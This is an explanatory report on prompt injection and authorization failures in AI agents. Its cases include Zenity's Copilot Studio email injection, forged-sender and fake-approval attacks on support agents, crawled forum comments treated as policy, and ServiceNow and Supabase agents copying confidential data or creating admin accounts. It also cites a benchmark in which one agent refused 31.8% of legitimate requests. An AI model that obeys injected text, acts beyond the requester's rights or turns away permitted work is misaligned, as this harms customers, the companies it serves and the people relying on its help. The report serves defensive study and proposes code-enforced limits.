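| Field in reservation 24 | Right to edit the whole record | Rights set field by field |
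|---|---|---|
| Travel dates | Read and change | Read and change |
| Number of guests | Read and change | Read and change |
| Price per night | Read and change | Read only |
| Card number | Read and change | No access |

If the agent can edit the whole record, the maker has to put the rest of the policy in the system prompt, perhaps as a sentence telling the agent never to change a price. The two arrangements work the same way for most customers, but they differ when something in the conversation leads the model to write a tool call that sets the price to $0. The first arrangement allows the change, because the agent's account may edit that record and the database has no access to the prompt. The second refuses it, however often the model would break the rule in the prompt. Researchers have measured that rate for a payment agent.

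Databases offered this kind of control long before agents existed. Microsoft's *Column-level security to control access* explains how it works in Dataverse, a database for business applications. An administrator can grant separate rights to read a column, to fill it in when creating a record, and to update it later. In its example, sales managers can read customers' mobile numbers, vice presidents can also change them, and salespeople see only asterisks. The restriction applies to every request for the data, whether it comes from a browser, another program or a report. Tenable kept its records in SharePoint, and it recommends limiting an agent's write access to particular fields even if that means splitting up the data. The prices could go in a separate list that the agent can only read.

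Locking the price also stops the agent from updating it when a booking changes. If the customer moves her trip from March to August, the nightly rate might rise to $1,400. Ordinary code then has to take the new dates, look up the rate and write it to the record. Copilot Studio can do this with a rule-based workflow, which *Copilot Studio Tools*, a Microsoft training exercise, calls "essential for business logic that must always be consistent".

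However, a maker can undo the protection while setting up the workflow. According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, the model fills in a workflow's inputs from the conversation by default, but the maker can choose a fixed value, a variable or a formula instead. If the price is an input and the maker keeps the default, the workflow will write the model's number into the locked field. The workflow should accept only the reservation number and the dates, and calculate the price itself.

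Whether the lock works also depends on whose account the agent uses. In Dataverse, system administrators keep their access to a secured column. If an administrator builds the agent and connects it with her own credentials, the agent can change the price too.

None of this stops one customer from reading another's reservation. To prevent that, the application has to take the customer's identity from her login and return only her bookings. Instructing the model to verify identity is a poor substitute, because the model has to fetch a booking before it can compare the name on it with the name the customer gives. With Tenable's tool, the card number would arrive in the same result, and the model would have to withhold something already in its context. Removing the model's access to the card field would protect the card numbers even if the identity check failed, but a stranger could still learn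 where somebody was travelling.

### The replica of McKinsey's agent

Zenity, which sells security products for agents, had demonstrated a larger leak at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in August 2025. The demonstration was based on a video Microsoft released in October 2024 to advertise Copilot Studio, in which the consulting firm McKinsey showed its customer-service agent. The agent monitored an inbox, looked up each client's earlier projects and forwarded the client's request to a suitable consultant.

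Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified copy with an inbox open to anyone, a file showing which employee handled each account, a tool for sending email, and access to customer records in Salesforce, a widely used system for managing them. According to Mitchell's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (2025), the Salesforce system was a sandbox, or test environment.

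The researchers, as outsiders, emailed injected instructions to the agent. It replied with the names of its files and tools, including some internal to Copilot Studio. It later sent the complete file of account handlers, about ten rows, and then customer records from Salesforce. Nobody at the imaginary company had to open a message or click anything. Zenity Labs describes receiving dozens of customer records, as many as would fit in one email, though it presents this as the theft of the entire customer database.

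As with the travel agent, the tools allowed far more than the job required. This agent only needed to look up the client who had written in and email the colleague responsible for that client, but it could look up any client and email anyone. If code had restricted outgoing mail to the employees in the file, the records would have stayed inside the company even after the injection succeeded.

### Microsoft's fix

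Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty four days later, rating the problem critical. Zenity tested the fix and found that its messages no longer worked.

Microsoft did not explain what it had changed. Zenity Labs inferred from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that screens incoming text for likely injections, which had learned to block these particular messages. Like the NCSC, the researchers considered this inadequate because attackers can reword their messages, and they compared it to adding one sample of malware to a blocklist. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of the Black Hat talk, lists the problem as fixed but explains that this means "injection we used no longer works". Mitchell reports that Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told the press that such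 hijacking "is not a vulnerability you can fix".

Bargury is right about the classifier, although it does stop people from copying a published attack. His claim is too broad if it includes the damage, because a limit on whom the agent could email would have contained that. Only the maker could have set this limit, because the maker knows whom the agent needs to email.

### How common the mistake is

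Both companies built their own targets and filled them with invented or test data. The demonstrations show that a maker can use the platform's standard tools, write sensible instructions and still end up with an agent that gives away records or trips, but they can't show how many working agents have the same flaw. Tenable chose the tools, the instructions and the requests, and did not report how many requests failed. Zenity copied what it could learn about McKinsey's agent from a video, and McKinsey may have had safeguards that the video didn't show.

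The companies also sell protection against the problems they demonstrated. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, a site for Microsoft administrators, expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but calls Zenity's report "sobering reading". Zenity's research article said that agents are unsafe even when people build them "just right", but a later page promoting its product for Copilot Studio described the demonstration agent as misconfigured. The later description is fairer, although the configuration imitated one that Microsoft had advertised.

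Zenity found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents reachable from the internet. According to Mitchell, Zenity warned that all of them were wide open to similar injections, but *Pwn the Enterprise* says only that the researchers found them. Some may have had no sensitive data and no tools worth misusing.

Better evidence comes from Microsoft, which can see how its customers configure agents. In February, Microsoft (2026) described ten mistakes that its security researchers had observed in real organisations. They include agents that anyone can use without logging in, agents that run on their maker's credentials, and agents that let the model choose who receives an email, as Zenity's replica did. Microsoft wrote that readers might be surprised how often such agents exist. It published no counts, but it did publish searches that administrators can run to find these agents in their own organisations.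 The error Tenable demonstrated, an editing permission that also covers the price, is not among the ten. It would be harder to search for, because the settings alone don't show which fields a customer should be able to change.

### What Microsoft now advises

Under the February guidance, the model should not decide at runtime who receives an email, which outside addresses the agent contacts, or how sensitive actions proceed. At a travel company, it should not decide the price of a booking either. In June, Microsoft (2026) added the principle of "least agency, not just least privilege", which addresses what OWASP calls excessive autonomy, and advised companies to require human approval for high-impact actions. Copilot Studio has a setting, off by default, that asks the user to confirm before a tool runs. But as with the shop's refunds, the approval has to come from the company, not the customer.

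Much of the other guidance concerns credentials. When an agent runs on its maker's account, everyone who uses it can access whatever the maker can. Microsoft lets administrators block this, so that each user must sign in and the agent gets only that user's permissions. The option became generally available on 25 August 2026 and is off by default, according to a Microsoft notice that itelio reposted.

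This works well for an assistant that serves employees, but it would probably have broken both demonstration agents. A travel company's customers don't normally have accounts in its SharePoint. Microsoft also warns that agents that run in the background will fail under this setting because nobody is there to sign in, and Zenity's replica ran in the background. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* explained in November 2026 that some agents can now have their own Microsoft 365 account with limited permissions. An administrator can restrict that account, but somebody still has to work out which fields the agent needs.

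Microsoft announced more controls in October. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presented them as a way to contain the risk from agents. *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the controls grant access for each task and tighten it as an agent's risk score rises. Per-task access would have protected the price in Tenable's example only if permission to change a date did not include permission to change the price. The agent's risk score might not have risen, since updating bookings was its normal work.

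Copilot Studio scans an agent before its maker publishes it and warns about risky settings. Microsoft lists three settings that trigger a warning: letting people use the agent without logging in, connecting tools with the maker's credentials, and sharing the agent with the whole organisation. The scan does not warn the maker that customers will be able to edit a price.

Even a limit that the platform enforces may cover only one route to the data. In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (2026) describes a demonstration with three agents for sales, finance and inventory, all connected to one MCP server that he had written. Copilot Studio gave each agent only its own share of the server's eight tools, and the model could not override this. But Gomez found that he had never written a matching check on the server. The server did not authenticate callers, so anyone who could reach its address could bypass the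 agents and their limits.

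## Customer-service agents that take instructions by email

Inti De Ceukelaire, a Belgian security researcher, tested customer-service agents that real companies were running, whereas Tenable and Zenity attacked agents they had built themselves. He presented the results at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, write that the work earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties over a few weekends, without automated scanners. Companies pay these bounties to people who report security flaws to them.

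The payments are good evidence that some companies agreed they had a problem. But they give little indication of how common the problem is, because the write-up does not name the companies or report how many agents withstood the tests. De Ceukelaire is also a founding member of Intigriti, the bug bounty company that published the write-up.

Most of the findings concern email. When a customer logs in to a company's website, the application can attach her login to every request she makes. If she emails the support address instead, the application must work out from her message alone who she is and what the company has already agreed to.

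### The sender's address as proof of identity

The sender of an email can put any address in the "From" line. Support software commonly uses that address to find the customer's record, so that her order history appears next to her message. This is harmless if a wrong match only shows an employee the wrong orders. But Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that some agents treated the address as proof that the account's owner had written. An outsider could then get such an agent to edit the customer's profile, read her billing statements or transfer her money, if the agent had the tools. In some cases the outsider could also receive the agent's reply.

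Like the people who used Meta's account-recovery assistant, the senders supplied the evidence of their own identity. *Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020) describes three standards for checking an email's sender. Under SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) can publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server can add a cryptographic signature. DMARC compares the domain in the "From" line with the domain that SPF or DKIM has verified.

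When email authentication works, it identifies a domain and not a person. If a message from a Gmail address passes the checks, it came through Gmail, and the recipient relies on Gmail to stop one user from writing as another. Even a message from the right mailbox may not express its owner's wishes, because mail software sends some messages automatically. One of De Ceukelaire's findings depended on a message that was technically authentic but that the customer had not decided to send.

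A sender check is therefore enough for sorting mail but too weak for moving money. Before making any change to an account, the application should ask the customer to log in and confirm that specific change there. Replying only to the address on file would keep the customer's billing statement private, but it would not undo a transfer.

Telephone support has the same weakness. Some automated phone lines accept a caller whose number matches the one on the account, although callers can fake their numbers. Others ask for a fact such as the last four digits of a Social Security number. Those digits have only 10,000 possible values, so the check is useful only if the company limits wrong guesses for each account. If the count restarts with every call, an attacker can call back and keep guessing. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report taking over an account by guessing the digits. They also found a chat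 agent that did not tie its count of wrong guesses to the account. The phone line and the chat agent both needed one count per account, shared by every channel.

Language models now answer some of these calls too. *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, a poster by Zhang at the same conference, presented an open-source tool that phones voice agents and tests, among other things, whether they will disclose information about other callers.

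### Two components, two customers

A company can check the sender of an email and still open the wrong account. In one of De Ceukelaire's findings, the mail system verified one address in a message but the agent looked up the account belonging to another, so an outsider who passed the check as himself received a customer's data. In a second case, which involved an ordinary lookup by email address, the outsider gave his own address, but the customer database treated the same characters as a request for somebody else's profile. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that neither of the two programs that read the address in this case is "technically wrong".

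An email has several fields that identify a sender. One gives the user who transmitted the message and another the user who composed it, and they can legitimately differ, for instance when a company hires a mailing service. Chen and colleagues point out that nothing in the original design makes these fields agree. A mail filter can therefore work correctly by checking the transmitter while a support tool works correctly by looking up the author. The company's security depends on both programs identifying the same person, but neither is designed to check that they do.

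Engineers who test the filter and the support tool separately will find that both meet their specifications. Chen and colleagues studied such combinations years before companies attached agents to their inboxes. They tested 10 popular email providers and 19 email clients (the programs and web pages in which people read mail). Every one was vulnerable to at least some of the 18 types of attack they had found. They attribute this partly to vague standards, which developers interpret differently. Developers also try to accept malformed messages, and each program interprets these in its own way. Vern Paxson, one of the three researchers, said in Dark Reading's *Email Security Features Fail to Prevent Phishable 'From' Addresses* (2020) that the providers "followed the spec, but they just did it in a different way".

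To fix this, the application should identify the customer only once. The code that verifies the sender should also find the account, then pass the other components an internal customer number instead of an email address. A fixed check can compare that number with the account in each tool call. If a message could be read as having more than one sender, the application should refuse to act on it and ask the customer to log in. This will inconvenience a few legitimate customers with unusual mail software, but that seems better than giving someone access to another customer's account.

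The model can add to the confusion by copying an address from the conversation into a tool call, because another component may then interpret the address differently.

### An approval typed by the customer

Email replies usually quote the earlier messages below the new text. Support software uses these quotations to display the exchange as a conversation, with each message under its author's name. In an example from Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, an outsider sent a message containing a fake quotation in which the company appeared to approve a refund. The software displayed the quotation as the company's own message, and the agent accepted it as internal approval, which led to a $4,200 refund.

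The shop customer who had been in hospital asked for an exception to the 30-day rule, whereas this outsider claimed that the company had already granted one. That claim is harder for a model to judge, because a well-behaved agent ought to honour what its colleagues have promised, and the model can't tell from the wording whether they promised it. The company should keep approvals in a record that only staff can write to, and the refund tool should check that record for the order number and the amount. The software can also display the company's stored copies of the messages it sent and ignore the customer's quotations of them.

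De Ceukelaire also found that a staff member who reviews an agent's work may not see the same content that the agent read.

### A public comment as company policy

Support agents often answer policy questions from an index of the company's help pages. A program called a crawler collects the pages and splits them into short passages, and the application adds the relevant passages to the model's context. If the crawler collects everything on the company's website, it may also collect text that the public has posted there.

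Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a comment on a company's forum mentioning a nonexistent discount code. Once the crawler had indexed the comment, the agent could offer the code to customers who asked about discounts, and staff saw the comment cited as if it were an internal document. A user's profile page could enter the index in the same way and influence the agent's conversations with other people. In another case, the agent's tool for looking up offers could return a file that a user had uploaded.

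An invented discount code mostly wastes people's time if the checkout rejects it. The danger is greater when the agent can act on what it reads. Suppose a comment on the shop's forum says kettles can be returned within 90 days. An agent that takes its refund policy from an index that includes the forum might then issue refunds on day 45 to honest customers who had never seen the comment. Code that checks the purchase date against the shop's actual return period would stop those refunds.

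A page can be on the company's website without it being clear who can edit it, so the company should choose which pages to index by who has edit access. Offers and discount codes should come from the system that issues them, which already has to track which ones are valid.

### Ticket Trick

De Ceukelaire had exploited a similar confusion nine years earlier. GitLab, which hosts software projects, gave each project its own gitlab.com email address where users could report problems. GitLab's staff used a chat workspace on Slack that anyone with a gitlab.com address could join, because the company treated such an address as proof of employment. According to The Next Web's *This hacker gained access to hundreds of companies through their helpdesk* (2017), De Ceukelaire registered with his own project's address, received Slack's confirmation message there and got in.

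De Ceukelaire called the weakness Ticket Trick. A second version worked on support websites that let people sign up with an email address without proving it was theirs, and then showed them every support request sent from that address. Half of the support products he examined had this flaw, and it got him into the Slack team of the video site Vimeo. *Hello from the other side. Interview with a bug bounty hunter* (De Cremer, 2017) describes the trick as "exploiting faulty business logic". De Ceukelaire told De Cremer that it had earned more than $20,000.

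The repairs did not require anyone to detect a suspicious message. GitLab made its Slack team invite-only. Slack made the address that sends its confirmation messages unpredictable, which protected companies whose support software was still faulty. De Ceukelaire recommended that companies use a separate domain for email addresses they give to the public. Bramus, in *Ticket Trick*, notes that GitHub had moved its users' web pages to a separate domain for the same reason. This separation would also help a crawler that collected only a company's main domain.

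Some of this protection later failed. In 2024 Daniel, a 15-year-old who looked for bugs in his free time, found that outsiders could read other people's requests in Zendesk, a widely used support product, because it did not check senders effectively and let anyone in an email exchange add others to it. He used this flaw to enter companies' Slack teams. Slack had begun to let users log in through other companies, whose confirmation messages lacked Slack's safeguard. Zendesk's first fix was mainly a stricter spam filter and blocks on particular kinds of message, and it promised further work on checking senders.

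Forged senders and misused company domains caused security problems in support software long before companies added agents to it. In most of those cases, intruders gained access to messages and then had to use what they found. An agent, however, can carry out a request in an email at any hour, before an employee has read it. It also accepts requests in ordinary language, so outsiders do not need to find a form or button for the action they want.

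Companies often use their support address to open accounts with other services, so password-reset codes for those accounts arrive in the same inbox as customers' requests. In 2017, De Ceukelaire had to gain access to a support ticket to read such a message. In 2026, according to Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, he found that an agent could retain an outsider's earlier request and send that person the code when it arrived. The company could prevent this by sending account codes to a mailbox the agent cannot read, or by restricting which outside addresses the agent can contact. Text in support requests can also reach agents that employees use, such as a developer's database assistant.

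### Disputes over what counts as a flaw

One of the 2026 reports concerned the AI assistant in Google's Chrome browser. When someone used the assistant to reply to an email, hidden text in that email could lead the assistant to disclose a confirmation code to an outsider. Google marked the report "Won't Fix", and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire give no reason for the decision.

Google has called indirect prompt injection the "primary new threat" for browsers with agents and offered $20,000 for demonstrated breaches of Chrome's new AI defences, according to TechRepublic's *Google Chrome’s New AI Security Aims to Stop Hackers Cold* (2025). Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* reports that Google does not treat an odd or wrong answer as a security flaw, but does want reports of web pages that make the assistant take an unrequested action or reveal private information.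 De Ceukelaire's finding seems to belong in the second group. Google may have reasoned that the user asked for the reply and could read it before sending it. If so, the dispute is over whether the user's chance to spot a problem counts as a security check. That check is weak when someone uses the assistant to avoid writing a routine email, because they may not read the reply closely.

Vendors had rejected related reports before, saying the fault was outside their product. Microsoft told The Next Web in 2017 that Ticket Trick was "not a security vulnerability" in Yammer, its workplace chat service, because the attacker first had to compromise an account. In 2020 Microsoft set aside the findings of Chen and colleagues because the attacks relied on deceiving people. Zendesk's bounty program first rejected Daniel's report because forged senders were "out of scope".

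Each position is defensible if the vendor is responsible only for its own component. But a customer whose account an outsider gets into was using the whole system, and the company that assembled that system may be unable to fix a component it bought. When Daniel wrote to the companies that used Zendesk, some turned off the feature that let people add others to a conversation, while others replied that the problem was Zendesk's. Zendesk reopened the matter only after he had contacted its customers, and later refused him a bounty because he had contacted them.

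## Workplace assistants that act with more rights than the person asking

Companies also give agents to their own employees. The company usually knows who is asking because the employee has logged in, but the agent may still do things for her that she could not do herself. At DEF CON 34, Rodney Beede of Life360, which makes a location-sharing app, presented a month-long test of two assistants in Slack. Saturday helped with IT and security, and DevBot helped software developers.

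Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes assistants that acted through service accounts with too many rights instead of with the permissions of the employee asking. In threads with several people, an assistant leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. GitHub access continued after an explicit disconnection. The testers also obtained part of a service account's credentials and got a phishing message posted to an all-staff channel. Colleagues have more reason to trust such a message from the company's IT assistant than from an employee, who might have been able to post it under her own name.

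Both assistants were in production, but Beede's summary does not give the number of failed attempts, and AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026) publishes posters as submitted.

### How the employee's identity gets lost

Suppose Ana, an employee, asks a Slack assistant for a file of salary bands that only managers may open. Her request goes through five steps:

1. Slack knows Ana from her login and sends her message to the assistant's application, along with her user ID.
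2. The application adds the message to the context, and the model writes a tool call that names the file.
3. Ordinary code attaches a credential to the tool call and sends it to the file store.
4. The file store checks whether the owner of that credential may open the file.
5. The application posts the result in Slack, where everyone in the thread can read it.

The file store relies entirely on the credential from step 3. If that credential belongs to a service account that can open every file, the file store checks the assistant's rights and receives no indication that the request came from Ana. Ana gets the salary bands even though no one has used an invalid login.

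*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses nearly the same example to illustrate a confused deputy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking whose authority the agent is exercising and for what task, as well as which credential it holds.

### Three credentials for the same request

The application could instead use Ana's own rights. Many services support this through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on a user's account without the user's password. Ana approves the connection once, and the application receives a token, a string that the file store accepts as permission to act for her. When the application sends the tool call with Ana's token, the file store applies her rights and rejects the call.

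A third possibility is a token limited to one task, such as reading one named file in the next five minutes. A program other than the model must issue it, after checking Ana's rights. Her task requires the salary file, so a token based only on what the task needs would let her open it. The token should allow only actions that the task needs and the person is allowed to take.

The difference between the last two arrangements appears when Ben, a manager, uses the assistant.

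| Request | Shared service account | User's own token | Token limited to one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for the managers' file | Opens | Refused | Refused, if the issuer checks Ana's rights |
| Ben asks for the managers' file | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Ben asks for a summary of meeting notes, and text in the notes leads the model to request the managers' file | Opens | Opens | Refused |

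Ben asked only about the meeting, but the file store accepts his token because he is allowed to open the file. Ordinary OAuth permissions are too coarse to prevent this. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that they can allow an agent to make transfers but cannot limit it to a transfer of $100 to Bob. A newer standard can include such details, but each call then needs its own permission, which can mean asking the user to confirm every step.

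*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes existing technology that would help. With token exchange, an application trades a user's token for a new one that records who is acting for whom. The file store's log could then show that the assistant opened a file for Ben. With other kinds of token, any holder can narrow the token's permissions but nobody can widen them, so an assistant could give a second agent access to only the meeting notes.

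Service accounts still have legitimate uses. An assistant that resets an employee's forgotten password can't use her own token, because she has no right to reset passwords. It needs a more powerful account and a fixed check that the password it resets is hers.

### Changing the prompt instead of the tool

The French security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show what happens when an application doesn't check whether the person asking is allowed to see the data. When a patient logs in and asks about his medical history, the model calls a tool with a patient number, and the tool returns the matching record from a database of all patients. When the logged-in patient asked for another patient's record by number, he got it.

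Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt restricting the assistant to the records of the patient who had logged in. The model refused the same request. But when the researchers gave it a web page with hidden instructions, it fetched the other patient's record again.

The repaired tool compares the requested patient number with the one stored with the login. Quarkslab also offers a shorter version in which the tool takes no patient number and always uses the one from the login. To test the repair, the researchers restored the original, weaker prompt and repeated the injection, and the tool rejected the request. The database account could still read every record, so a shared account can be safe if ordinary code in front of it checks who is making the request.

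Quarkslab used Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, and showed one result for each arrangement. A current model might well have ignored the hidden instructions, which would make a leak less likely, but the tool would still return any record the model requested.

Current models also make mistakes about authorization when nobody is attacking them. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 100 office tasks, each in two versions. The request was normally the same in both, but a record in the company's systems made it permissible in one and forbidden in the other. To pass, an agent had to do the work in the permitted version and cause no violation in the forbidden one. The best configuration, GPT 6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the time. Zhao and Lin used trial runs to choose and harden the tasks, so this figure does not estimate how agents perform in ordinary offices.

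Gemini 4 Neon scored almost the same, 59.3%. Astra refused or put off 31.8% of legitimate requests. Neon refused far fewer, but in 34.3% of the forbidden versions it read protected records before checking whether it was allowed to. It then always declined the forbidden action. For the salary file, declining would come too late, because the contents would already be in the model's context when it found that Ana was not a manager.

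In a separate experiment, Zhao and Lin gave the agent a checklist of what to confirm, without the answers. On 12 tasks that restricted reading, the success rates of four models rose from between 30.6% and 86.1% to at least 97.2%. A better prompt can therefore greatly help an agent that forgets to check. But the experiment didn't include injected instructions, which defeated Quarkslab's prompt. Zhao and Lin also present the agent's judgement as an addition to technical enforcement, not a replacement for it.

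### Threads with several people

Passing on the user's token works only if the application knows whose token to use. In a Slack thread, Ana might ask a question, Ben add a detail, and a third colleague tell the assistant to go ahead. Slack records the author of each message, but the application may combine the messages before the model reads them.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the usual conversation format has a single role for "the user", so applications put everyone's messages under that role, with names as labels in the text. In one of their tests, a model had to guard confidential information such as salaries while several simulated employees questioned it, some falsely claiming to be authorized. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for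 privacy but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to answers.

These results make Beede's leaks in group threads unsurprising, but they do not show what caused them. The assistant might have misread who was asking, or the code might have attached the wrong person's credential. Code can prevent the second mistake by taking the user ID from the message that triggered the tool call and using only that user's token.

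Even when the assistant uses the token of the person asking, its answer can reach people who aren't allowed to see it. Suppose Ben asks for the salary bands in a thread that includes Ana, and only Ben has access to the file. The file store opens it for Ben, and the assistant posts the contents where Ana can read them. To prevent this, the application would have to check the rights of everyone in the thread or send the answer to Ben privately.

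### ServiceNow's agents and the administrator's rights

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published a finding by its researcher Aaron Costello about Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI agents. By default, these agents ran with the rights of whoever started the interaction.

Costello created a user who could file support tickets but not read other people's, and filed a ticket containing instructions as that user. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. The agent's job was harmless, but it followed the instructions and called a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on at the time. In other tests, Costello got agents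 to make a user an administrator.

Every action used rights that the administrator had. The fault lay in ServiceNow's default configuration, which put agents published to the same channel in one team and let them find each other, often without the customer noticing. This led to a leak because one of the agents could edit a wide range of records with an administrator's rights. If the categorising agent had been alone, with permission only to read that ticket and fill in its category, the same instructions would have achieved little.

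ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that it was not a bug in the AI, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", according to The Hacker News (2025). He still found it alarming, which was reasonable because a company using the defaults would have had no sign that a ticket-sorting agent could reach an agent with editing tools.

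AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring these agents, recommends putting them in separate teams and having a user confirm each use of a powerful tool. ServiceNow has also added a way to reduce the rights that an agent inherits. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, dates this feature, role masking, to December 2025. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, describes the choices:

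- An "AI user" has fixed roles, whoever starts the agent, much like a service account.
- A "dynamic user" takes on the roles of the person who starts the agent, which is the default.
- Role filtering limits a dynamic user to roles that the agent's builder has approved.

Role filtering helps when an employee with broad permissions starts an agent that does not need them. It could have stopped the ticket-sorting agent from making somebody an administrator. But it restricts an agent to the permissions its general job requires, not to those the current task requires. If the job requires a role that can read all tickets, the agent can still read a confidential ticket when it is supposed to be categorising another.

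*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested access tokens limited to individual tasks. Five small models worked on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and the text they read included injected instructions. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next tool call and submitted the identical call with a broad token and with tokens that allowed only the actions and resources for that task. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the calls caused a harmful action with the broad token. None did with the task-limited tokens, although the injected instructions had worked on the models just as often.

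The zero is weak evidence that the tokens prevent harm, because the experiment defined harm as carrying out a call outside the task's permissions, and the tokens enforced those same permissions. The finding that the limited tokens never blocked a permitted call is more informative. However, the researcher had written the permissions for each scenario in advance. A company would need a way to produce permissions for whatever its employees ask, without letting text in a ticket or a meeting note influence them.

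### BodySnatcher

Costello next found that an outsider could impersonate ServiceNow users. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher and published it in January 2026. The flaw was in the connection that outside chat services and agents use to send messages to ServiceNow. ServiceNow had given every customer's system the same secret for this connection, so anyone who learned it could use it on any of those systems. The software then identified users by email address, without asking for a password or a second factor.

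These were ordinary authentication faults, and AppOmni judged the risk from them alone to be "relatively minimal". ServiceNow's older chatbot could only follow workflows that developers had written, so an impostor could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. But ServiceNow also shipped an example agent that could create records in any table, including user accounts and their roles. Costello impersonated an administrator and had this agent create a new administrator account for him.

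The model carried out a clear request that appeared to come from an administrator, so nobody had to deceive it about the task. Limiting the agent to the user's rights would not have helped, because the system had already accepted the impostor as the administrator. The agent asked for confirmation before creating the account, but it asked the impostor, who confirmed. A fixed rule that no agent may create administrators would have blocked this.

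Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and gave patches to customers that run their own, according to The Hacker News (2026). ServiceNow also replaced the shared secret and removed the agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". A US government assessment added to the record in January listed no known exploitation.

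Such an attack could be hard to notice afterwards. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether someone impersonated the user who started a conversation. An investigator would have to look for other evidence, such as an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an outside email address.

### When the model has no part in the leak

A company can lose the same kinds of data without anyone sending a message to its assistant. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx, describes a large organisation that had left a debugging setting on in its assistant's public web application. An error page revealed the administrator's password. The administrator's panel showed every conversation and users' live Microsoft tokens in plain text. One token could read the profile of anyone in the organisation, which had millions of employee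 accounts.

The researchers, from the security company SRLabs, did not blame the agent, and changing the model or its prompt would not have helped. But the assistant increased the damage because it had collected its users' tokens and conversations in one place. Rehme and colleagues note that AI applications accumulate such credentials by design.

An application that passes on users' own tokens may store one for each of thousands of employees, which gives a thief more to steal than the single, though powerful, credential of a shared service account. *Delegation Without Trust* describes tokens tied to a key that only the legitimate program holds, so someone who copies the token alone cannot use it. Short expiry times also help, as long as the application cannot renew the tokens indefinitely. When an employee disconnects her account, the connected service has to stop accepting the old token,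 which evidently did not happen with the GitHub access in Beede's test.

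## A customer's support ticket read by a developer's database assistant

In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated a data leak with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for application developers. The demonstration closely resembled Costello's later ServiceNow test, in which an administrator's agent followed instructions in another user's ticket. In the Supabase case, a developer asked her assistant to list the latest support tickets, which she was allowed to read. A customer had put instructions for the assistant in one of them. The assistant followed the instructions and copied private data into the ticket, where the customer could read it.

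### Row-level rules and the key that skips them

The developer was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. She had connected it to the database through Supabase's MCP server, a program that offers the database to a model as a set of tools. The private data was a table of integration tokens, credentials that let an application use other services. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a company blog post, lists the access that each party had:

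| Party | Support tickets | Private tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Creates her own tickets and messages | No access |
| Support worker | Reads and answers | No access |
| Developer's agent | Reads and changes everything | Reads and changes everything |

Row-level security kept customers out of each other's tickets. A customer with permission to read the whole ticket table could read everyone's tickets. A row-level rule adds a condition that the database tests for each row, for example that the customer number in the row matches the one in the login. A customer who requests all tickets then gets only her own. Supabase's *Securing your data* explains that an application can safely expose its public key when these rules are on, because the database checks every request against them. It also warns that secret keys and "service role" keys bypass the rules. Those keys are for trusted code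 that has to work across all customers, such as a monthly billing program.

The agent connected with the service role, so the database never checked the row-level security conditions. Supabase responded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass row-level security and that the rules "remain fully enforced", but it acknowledged that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. The rules still applied to customers and support workers, but not to the connection that leaked the data.

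If the agent had connected with the support worker's role, it could have listed the tickets, which was all the developer's request required, and the database would have blocked it from reading the tokens. But developers also use such an assistant to redesign tables and repair data, so they tend to give it enough access for the most demanding job and leave that access in place for the others.

### The lethal trifecta

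*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. This test is useful because people can apply it to a set of tools without predicting what the model will do. Willison writes that researchers constantly report such thefts from commercial products, and that vendors have promptly fixed almost all of the reported flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data leaves. Vendors can't do this for users who connect tools from several makers themselves.

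The Supabase case had all three capabilities: access to private data (the tokens), exposure to untrusted content (the ticket), and a way to send data out (the agent's right to add a message to the ticket). Willison (2025) points out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that most such attacks rely on a user combining several MCP servers, whereas this server supplied all three capabilities by itself. A developer could easily overlook the way out, because the agent didn't need an email tool or a web connection, only permission to write somewhere the customer was allowed to read.

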